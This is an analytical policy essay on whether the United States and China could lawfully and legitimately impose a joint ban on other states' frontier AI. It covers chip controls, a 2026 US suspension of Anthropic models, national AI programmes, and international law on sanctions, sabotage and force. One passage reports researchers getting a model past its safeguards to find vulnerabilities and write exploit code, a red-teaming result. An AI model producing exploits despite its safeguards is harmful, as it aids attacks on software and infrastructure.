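China would help enforce a joint ban, but it has itself been the target of a similar policy for four years. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their own chipmaking machines in 2023, under American pressure.

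### China under the chip controls

The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, an H100 with slower connections, until the United States restricted that chip too a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about eight weeks to train the model underlying R1. Its engineers rewrote some of the low-level software to cope with the slow connections.

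The restrictions on chipmaking machines have been harder to get around. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced equipment, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines and puts each wafer through them several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Huawei makes up for weaker processors by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system of 2025 links 384, while the competing Nvidia system has 72. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's but used nearly four times the electricity. India's PARAM computer relied on the same idea, but China can afford to use it on a much larger scale.

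American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved H100, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying some American chips, to protect Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

Estimates of the remaining gap vary. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months in 2025, the research institute Epoch AI calculated an average of seven months since 2023, and in September 2026 Trump claimed it was a year or more. The gap in computing power is much larger. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at more than 75 per cent and Europe's at 5 per cent. That leaves less than 20 per cent for China and everyone else, so the United States has more than 3.75 times as much as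 China.

One can only infer whether this experience makes China less willing to exclude others. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and a joint ban would create such a group. But China also condemned the nuclear powers' monopoly in 1963, then joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so it may object less to exclusion when it is one of the states imposing it. The chip controls have also pushed China to build an industry that could supply other excluded countries, if it decided it would rather sell to them than join a ban.

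### The American suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could find weaknesses in their own software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

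Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the US order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier American controls had covered chips and tools, not access to AI itself, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

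The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order denied America's allies a capability they could have got from China.

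Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the foreigners who lost access were mostly in friendly countries. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, had been using Mythos 5 to check systems such as water and energy supplies. No European bank had been given Mythos, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, but any that used Fable lost access to it. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*), though it had been available for only three days.

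On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, the commerce secretary confirmed (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic was still discussing with the government that day when its international partners could use Mythos again. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks' absence.

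The allies' complaints do not seem to have ended the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the commerce secretary's letter cited the company's promises on security and on standards for future models.

The European Commission said US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate against partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Evian, which began three days after Washington ordered the controls, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could cut people off overnight. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said democratic countries needed unrestricted access to advanced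 models to protect their infrastructure. The leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, but Clubic reports that they reached no agreement. Though the Commission had criticised the controls, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly (The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI as they hash out*).

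Nobody at the summit is reported to have threatened the United States. However, three weeks is a short time, and people could still use Anthropic's older models.

### Building national models

The order gave European politicians a vivid argument for building their own AI, but most of the programmes they pointed to already existed. A week after the order, the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium to build an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition to select a builder had begun in February, according to Pala (2026) in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. Britain had announced its £500 million Sovereign AI unit by April. The unit offers each chosen startup up to a million hours of processor time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more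 get first backing*.

The Italian company Domyn leads EUROPA. The project can use up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, and Domyn has its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips (Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026)). The planned model will have more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, has borrowed $830 million against 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris, according to the newsletter aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. Mistral was worth $13.7 billion in early 2026. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, about seventy times as much. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, thinks Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across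 Europe*).

In 2025 India's government promised the startup Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months to build a model for Indian languages.

All these projects run on American-designed chips. The projects make it harder for Washington to switch off a service, because a government that holds a copy of a model can keep running it, but they do much less to protect the supply of new chips. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the EU depends on foreign providers for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, and that European companies mostly choose performance over independence.

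Public money may not change this soon. In July the EU invited bids for seven AI "gigafactories" (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026). It also plans a €50 billion technology fund, but Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, argues that the fund depends on private investors whom the EU cannot compel to invest. Dada wants Europe's share of computing power to rise from 5 to 20 per cent within five years. Even if the world total only doubled in that time, Europe would need eight times its current computing power to reach that share.

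The European Commission seems to accept that Europe is behind. In its action plan of 7 July, it says that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

### Partners, hedgers and pools

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not think Europe can compete with models like Mythos, and would rather it secured access to them through contracts, data centre investments and trade threats. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in securing access through deals. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The following year the Emirati and American governments announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips to G42. The Emirates now has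 far more computing power than it could have built alone, but it needs American licences to expand or replace it.

Singapore hedges between the United States and China. In 2025 its national AI programme adapted a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asian languages. Singapore could use one company's models if the other stopped publishing, but if Washington and Beijing together stopped both from publishing, it would have only the versions it had already downloaded.

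Some countries are pooling their resources instead. European governments have agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a joint laboratory with private companies, to reduce their reliance on American and Chinese providers. It has initial funding of just over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

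Dada proposes a broader coalition that would bargain for access. Its members would include the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which each control part of the chip supply chain. She points out that any one of these advantages is fragile, because new technology could make it redundant and the United States could overpower the country that holds it.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the British institute Chatham House, recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging. It treats some dependence on the United States and China as unavoidable. Most governments combine several of these approaches. The United Arab Emirates, for example, takes American chips and also asks for international oversight.

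### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, the signatories came from 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

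The signatories want three things:

- **From companies:** published safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **From governments and regional organisations:** common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted testing for countries in every region.
- **From UN members:** an effort to build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

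The first demand goes beyond anything Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves. The third is much more tentative. The statement includes no call for a halt, sets no threshold and gives the proposed institution no power to punish anyone. It is also not binding (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it and urged members to explore the new institution (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)).

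None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed the Call, including the United States and China. Of the ten countries listed earlier as having developers that a joint ban might cover, only Canada and the Emirates were among the original signatories. The Call therefore mostly represents countries that would be subject to the rules but have little frontier AI to give up.

Supporters of the call might still accept tough international limits. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders and so require international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). But the signatories asked for a body in which states would meet when a system became dangerous. This is very different from the United States and China presenting other states with a decision they have already made, even if such a body would have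 reached the same decision.

### The complaint about a duopoly

India stayed out of the Call. It has also stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, but it has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, objects to the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. It accepts that a direct channel could prevent misunderstandings, but warns that talks about strategic stability could turn into an attempt to write rules for everyone else. It recommends that India help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" now, before the two governments settle the definitions and present them to the world as fact.

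The Tribune is fairly hopeful about India's chances, because competition for markets may keep the United States and China from colluding and give India bargaining power. This is plausible at present. But a joint ban would become likely only if both governments came to fear other states' AI more than they wanted those states' business, and this bargaining power would then shrink when India most needed it. India's size and its value to both sides as a partner might give it leverage for longer.

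The comment fits Modi's request at the G7 for access, and the exemption India eventually got through its argument over nuclear weapons, but it is not a statement of government policy.

China also says the UN should be the main forum. Its 2023 initiative supports an international AI institution under the UN, in which countries of all sizes would have equal rights. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution proposed by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity. These positions suit China, which can usually find more support in the General Assembly than in a group led by the United States.

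Yet China did not sign a statement that asked UN members to explore such an institution, and three days later it agreed to a private dialogue with Washington. It may have disliked the demand for independent testing, or simply that others had written the text. So far it has not had to choose between the two forums, because the dialogue makes no rules for third countries, but a joint ban would force it to.

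### Which responses could defeat a joint ban

The limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low enough that most of the national programmes would exceed it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token (a fragment of a word) for each parameter the model uses. Suppose EUROPA's model uses only a tenth of its 400 billion parameters for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Training would then take 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit.

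The programmes also have enough chips to do it quickly. The table treats every chip as an H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed. Most of them are newer and faster, so the real times would be shorter:

| Developer | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (licensed purchases) | 35,000 | 20 hours |
| Mistral | 13,800 | 2 days |
| Domyn | 5,760 | 5 days |
| Sarvam AI | 4,096 | 7 days |

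On the same assumptions, a single British startup that received the full million hours could perform 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Singapore's approach fits the draft better, because training a 32-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would probably need approval but would not be prohibited.

None of these programmes is close to catching up with the leading American companies, but exceeding the limit is much easier. The programmes are publicly known, so inspectors could easily find them. Washington and Beijing could together cut off new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete, but that would take several years, and better algorithms would make the existing chips more useful in the meantime. States could therefore use national computing to defeat a ban enforced only by an embargo, but probably not one that also included inspections and a credible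 threat of force.

The search for "trusted partner" status, the Call and the Tribune's proposal are all attempts to gain a say in the rules or an exception to them. So far, even the countries building their own models have mostly wanted secure access and shown little interest in a race to superintelligence. That is an inference from their behavior while they can still buy chips and use American models. A permanent ban would give them a stronger reason to resist than the three-week suspension did.

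The excluded states' best chance of resisting a ban would be to withhold the help needed to enforce it. American companies depend on ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips as much as other companies do, so a coalition that controlled both could threaten the enforcers as well as evade them. No such coalition exists. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and the Dutch have already given way to Washington over sales to China, though it would be harder to persuade them to help with a ban that also applied to them.

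## What international law permits

A state that develops AI against the wishes of the great powers probably breaks no international law by doing so. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and a treaty between two states creates no duties for a third without its consent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in Nicaragua v. United States that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The same principle presumably allows a state to train a language model without other states' permission.

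So the legal question is what the two powers may do to make her stop:

| Measure | The two powers alone | If the target consents | If the Security Council decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Usually lawful for their own exports | Consent unnecessary | Every UN member must stop selling |
| Sanctions | Mostly lawful, but other states need not join | Consent unnecessary | Every UN member must join |
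| Cyber sabotage | Unlawful if it does serious physical damage; disputed below that | Lawful within the terms of the consent | Lawful |
| Air strikes | Unlawful except in self-defence | Advance consent is legally doubtful | Lawful |

### Chips and sanctions

Governments may generally stop their own companies from exporting, subject to trade law. World Trade Organization rules forbid most export limits but make an exception for essential security interests, for example in the arms trade or during an emergency in international relations. China challenged the American controls on chip exports under these rules in December 2022. A final ruling is unlikely because, since 2019, the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases.

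Washington also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Other governments dispute such claims, and since 1996 EU law has forbidden European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Without claiming this authority, the two powers would have to persuade the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to stop their own sales.

The Nicaragua case also covered sanctions. The court found that the United States' near-total trade embargo broke a friendship treaty with Nicaragua, but not the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Many developing countries consider economic coercion unlawful, and a 1970 General Assembly declaration supports that view, but the court's ruling favors the great powers' position.

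Seizing the foreign reserves of the minister's country would be harder to justify, since international law generally protects a state's property. A government may sometimes do it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law, but only against a state that has broken the law. If her country had joined an agreement like MIRI's and then exceeded its limits, it would be open to countermeasures, so signing would expose it to more lawful pressure than staying out.

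Neither power may send inspectors to another state's data centre without that state's consent, but both may press for it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. Developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure but got only a declaration condemning it. The two powers may therefore threaten to cut off a state's trade to get its consent, but may not threaten to bomb it.

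If the Security Council found a threat to the peace and ordered sanctions under Article 41, trade rules would no longer be an obstacle, because members' duties under the UN Charter override their duties under other treaties. The Dutch and South Korean governments would have to carry out the sanctions.

### Cyber sabotage

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Governments still disagree about when hacking counts as force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), written by a group of lawyers led by Michael Schmitt, says that hacking counts as force when its scale and effects resemble those of a physical attack. Stuxnet, a program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, would probably qualify. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have made it, but neither has publicly offered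 a legal defense of it.

Hacking a data centre's cooling system until the chips burned out would be physical sabotage, much like Stuxnet. Corrupting the training data, an early step in the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, would break nothing physical. France said in 2019 that a foreign state's cyberattack on its systems violates its sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, though it accepted that states may not use hacking to coerce another state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether to develop AI is probably such a matter, so ruining a national project could be unlawful even on the British view.

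A state that sabotages another's AI project could claim self-defence, but Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. A government can't easily do that and keep the operation secret.

### Imminent attack and preventive force

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar cited in Middle East Eye, distinguishes three readings. The strictest allows a state to use force only once an attack has begun. The second also allows force against an imminent attack. The third allows preventive force against a threat that may arise later.

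Many states in the Global South accept only the first reading, while the United States and some others accept the second. The usual test for the second reading comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no choice of means. Few lawyers accept the third reading.

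After the attacks of September 2001, some lawyers argued that waiting until the last moment had become too dangerous. In *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Schmitt would allow a state to strike first if its enemy has committed itself to attacking and can do so, and if the state is about to lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, he considers the strike preventive and lawful only if the Security Council authorises it.

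The minister's training run comes closest to meeting the last condition, because her engineers could copy a finished model abroad. But her government has threatened nobody, and an unfinished model can't be used to attack anyone. Schmitt would count a capability that a state will probably acquire soon, if the state could then hide the weapon. But he was discussing Iran, whose leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades.

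Supporters of a ban mostly fear that developers will lose control of a superintelligence, and an accident is not an armed attack. The legal argument that fits best is necessity, under which a state may break a rule if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The standard example is Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker that was leaking oil off Cornwall. But necessity does not excuse aggression against another state, so at most it might cover corrupting a project's training data.

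In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff in which each superpower threatens to bomb the other's data centres. This could therefore break the UN Charter even if neither side attacked.

MIRI's draft treaty tries to solve the problem by having members agree in advance to one another's Protective Actions. It is doubtful that a treaty can do this, because the ban on force is widely accepted as a peremptory norm, which states cannot contract out of. Members of the African Union have accepted the Union's right to intervene in their countries in cases such as genocide, but the Union must decide to do so collectively, while the MIRI draft would let one member attack alone. Countries that never signed the treaty would not have consented.

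### The raids on Iraq and Iran

The Security Council gave its clearest verdict on preventive force twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), all fifteen members, including the United States, condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but they imposed no sanctions on Israel. They noted that Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, and that inspectors had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) quotes the American position at the time, that a state's capacity to destroy another is not a sufficient basis for defensive force.

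The resolution also recognised the right of all states, especially developing ones, to peaceful "technological and nuclear development". The minister could quote this passage. But it is about nuclear energy, and no international inspectors could vouch for her project as they had for Iraq's.

When Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, both governments kept quiet and there was little protest. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that such silence does not create a new right to stop proliferation by force. He thinks the strikes on Iran in June 2025 were unlawful because Iran was not visibly preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were still under way, though Schmitt thought that case could be argued either way.

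The attack of February 2026 was harder to defend, because the earlier strikes had set Iran's programme back. Shortly before it began, Schmitt and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification existed. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the department's legal adviser argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, and so did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. He did not claim that Iran had been about to attack. Just Security replied that President Trump had himself declared the June war over, and that being in a conflict does not settle who had the right to start fighting.

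The American argument would not apply to a country that neither power has been fighting. According to one of its footnotes, the last effective chance to defend against a nuclear weapon may come before the enemy has one. That is closer to the case for an AI ban, but the footnote is also about openly hostile governments.

Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes how most international lawyers thought the 2026 attack illegal, yet many Western governments supported it or declined to judge it. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Some governments seemed to think the attack justified even if illegal, which is a moral rather than a legal claim.

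On 11 March the Council passed resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, but Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf without mentioning US* (2026) reports that it did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. The omission is poor evidence that the Council approved of those strikes, because the United States could have vetoed any criticism. If Washington and Beijing bombed a data centre together, either could veto a resolution condemning the attack.

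### Council rules for every state

The Security Council's orders to Iraq, North Korea and Iran each dealt with one country. Since 2001 it has also made rules for all states, which would suit an AI ban better.

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the Security Council adopted resolution 1373, which requires every state to prevent the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists a safe haven. Governments had already negotiated a treaty on terrorist financing, but only a handful had ratified it. The resolution made some of the treaty's main provisions binding on all states immediately. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that "for the first time in history, the Security Council enacted legislation".

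In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540 (*S/RES/1540*), which ordered all states to pass laws forbidding non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that this was quicker than negotiating a treaty, and that the resolution does not authorise force.

A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license large training runs by private companies. It would cover Mistral and Cohere but not government laboratories, just as resolution 1540 did not cover states' own weapons programmes. The Council would have to go beyond both resolutions to impose a general ban on states' own AI projects.

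The main objection, made by the American international lawyer José Alvarez in *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (2003), was that the United States was using the UN Security Council to make law for everyone else without the compromises that a treaty requires. Unlike sanctions on one country, which end when the crisis does, resolution 1373 has no limit in time or place.

The drafting of resolution 1540 supports part of this complaint. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the five permanent members discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members. The final text met many of the others' concerns, but the Acronym Institute found that some distrust remained, perhaps more because of the process than the result. India, which was not on the Council, warned that it would not accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament.

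In the Council's defence, both resolutions passed unanimously, with developing countries voting in favour. Every UN member also accepted the Council's authority by joining, though only five have a veto.

Courts provide only a limited check. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measure freezing the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN blacklist, because he had no proper chance to answer the case against him. A European AI company on a UN blacklist could sue on similar grounds.

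### What Britain, France and Russia could demand

A UN Security Council resolution would give Washington and Beijing the power to bind other suppliers and to use force lawfully, which they lack on their own. But Britain, France and Russia could each veto it, and each has its own AI developers to protect.

Russia, Britain and France could all ask for an exemption from the ban. The ban would then divide states as the Nonproliferation Treaty does, with the same five countries privileged, and the United States and China would have to tolerate three more developers. The two could instead offer concessions, as the Security Council did when it exempted the power station Russia was building at Bushehr from the sanctions on Iran.

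States that share an aim may still fail to pass a Security Council resolution. In April 2026, China and Russia vetoed a text on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, even though China relies on Gulf oil and the text had already been weakened to win votes, according to The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (2026).

The three would also have to consider how the ban might end, because lifting a resolution that has no expiry date takes another vote, which any permanent member can veto. In the 1990s the United States and Britain kept broad sanctions on Iraq in place after France and Russia wanted to ease them. If France accepted an AI ban with no expiry date, Washington or Beijing could keep the ban in place indefinitely. France would have good reason to insist on a date, like the one in the Council's resolution on the Iran deal, but excluded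 states could then prepare to start building as soon as the ban expired.

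## Whether a few powers may coerce the rest for global safety

Suppose Russia, France and Britain all got the terms they wanted, and the Security Council ordered the minister to stop her training run. She would have a legal duty to obey, but she could still believe that no small group of governments should have such power over her country. Someone could also think a ban was right even if no law supported it, as some governments seem to have thought about the 2026 attack on Iran.

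### The argument for stopping her

The case for coercion at its strongest goes roughly like this:

1. A frontier project could cause a catastrophe for people all over the world who never agreed to the risk.
2. People may use pressure, and as a last resort force, against someone who puts them in grave danger, if nothing milder works and they do less harm than they prevent.
3. Persuasion has failed.
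4. The United States and China can stop the project, and nobody else can.
5. Stopping it would do less harm than letting it continue.
6. So the United States and China may stop it.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical. Premise 5 is partly empirical, but it also depends on how one weighs a certain harm against an uncertain one. Premise 2 is a moral claim that few people apart from pacifists would reject outright.

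Many AI researchers take premise 1 seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. The majority put the chance below 10 per cent, and the survey did not cover any particular training run.

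*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a more general reason to worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments might have had to confiscate glass and raid people's homes, and would probably have lost many cities anyway.

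Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

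If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, somebody has to provide the missing government, and the United States and China are obvious candidates. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A passage quoted in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* calls it only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh.

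AI might also require less drastic measures than home-made bombs, because a frontier project currently needs thousands of chips. For synthetic biology, Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to everyone. An exclusive ban on AI would similarly leave the United States and China as the only providers, but nobody would be monitoring them.

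In *The Great Powers and International Order* (1977), the theorist Hedley Bull offers a reason to give the job to great powers in particular. For Bull, a great power is a strong state that other states recognise as having special rights and duties in maintaining order, and it has to adjust its policies accordingly. A power that ignored its duties would therefore weaken its claim to the rights. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) credits him with seeing that great powers can undermine world order as well as sustain it.

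Being able to solve a problem does not create a duty to solve it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for the mistake of assuming that an institution must solve a problem because it has the resources and nobody else is acting.

Premise 5 is the hardest to assess. Suppose that bombing the minister's data centre would kill 100 people, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion. If only expected deaths mattered, the attack would be worthwhile whenever it removed a risk of more than 1 in 80 million. If the attack also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 10 million, that would add 100,000 expected deaths and raise the threshold to about 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate the danger from one training run nearly that precisely. A government that reasoned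 this way could justify bombing almost anything it feared, which is a good reason to demand evidence of a specific danger as well.

Even if every premise holds, the argument justifies stopping only one dangerous project, just as a passer-by may take a drunk driver's keys without gaining the authority to police traffic. A great-power condominium claims a broader, standing right to decide who may build AI, and it expects other states to obey even when they think a particular decision is wrong.

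### Consent, hypocrisy and error

The minister's voters did not choose the American or Chinese government and cannot remove either. But nobody outside her country consented to the risk from her project, so either way some people must live with a decision they did not accept. Buchanan and Keohane add that requiring every state's consent would let dictatorships veto useful institutions. Bostrom thinks that people who value sovereignty might reasonably prefer even a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. That is a reason to accept some authority over AI, but a much weaker reason to accept joint American and Chinese authority if a body that included India and Brazil could do the work as well.

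The enforcers of an exclusive ban also create the risk they forbid others to create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American and Chinese projects together have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the minister's has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the total is 10.9 per cent. Stopping her project reduces it to 10 per cent, while stopping the American and Chinese projects reduces it to 1 per cent.

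Washington and Beijing could answer that a hypocrite may still be right about the danger, and that even 0.9 percentage points matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. They could add that every new competitor makes the leaders hurry, so her project adds more danger than its own 1 per cent. These points are fair, but premise 2 allows force only when nothing milder works, and the enforcers have not tried the milder option of offering to stop if she does.

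The great powers may also choose the wrong targets, or choose them for the wrong reasons. American companies would gain customers whenever Washington shut down a foreign rival. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq mainly to destroy weapons that it said were there. According to *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004), nine months later it arguably still had not shown even that it had good reason to believe the weapons existed.

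Waiting for certainty can be a mistake too. Buchanan and Keohane point out that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop. This supports acting on incomplete evidence, but not letting the government that would benefit from acting judge that evidence.

### Domination, development and authoritarian rule

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to enforcers who never made a mistake. On his account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without having to answer to her, whether or not he ever does, so even a kind master dominates his slave. Even if the United States and China approved every sensible application to train a model, they would still dominate the states that had to apply.

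A defender of the ban could reply that weaker states are already vulnerable to stronger ones, and would be far worse off if a rival alone had superintelligence. Buchanan and Keohane think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside it. That is plausible when the institution binds its powerful members. But under MIRI's draft, the two governments could rewrite the rules without anyone else's consent, so the other members would have little protection from them.

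Poorer countries would lose some of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, though the technical body could approve larger training runs that it judged safe, for medicine and other uses. Few poor countries could afford to train a frontier model, so under a general halt they would mainly lose improvements that foreign companies would otherwise have sold them, perhaps including better drugs. Under an exclusive ban they might still get those improvements, but the two enforcers could set the price and the political conditions.

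A ban could also strengthen authoritarian government. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries, though the home government could supervise. A Canadian scientist might have to explain her work to a Chinese government official. The two countries' officials could also place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research.

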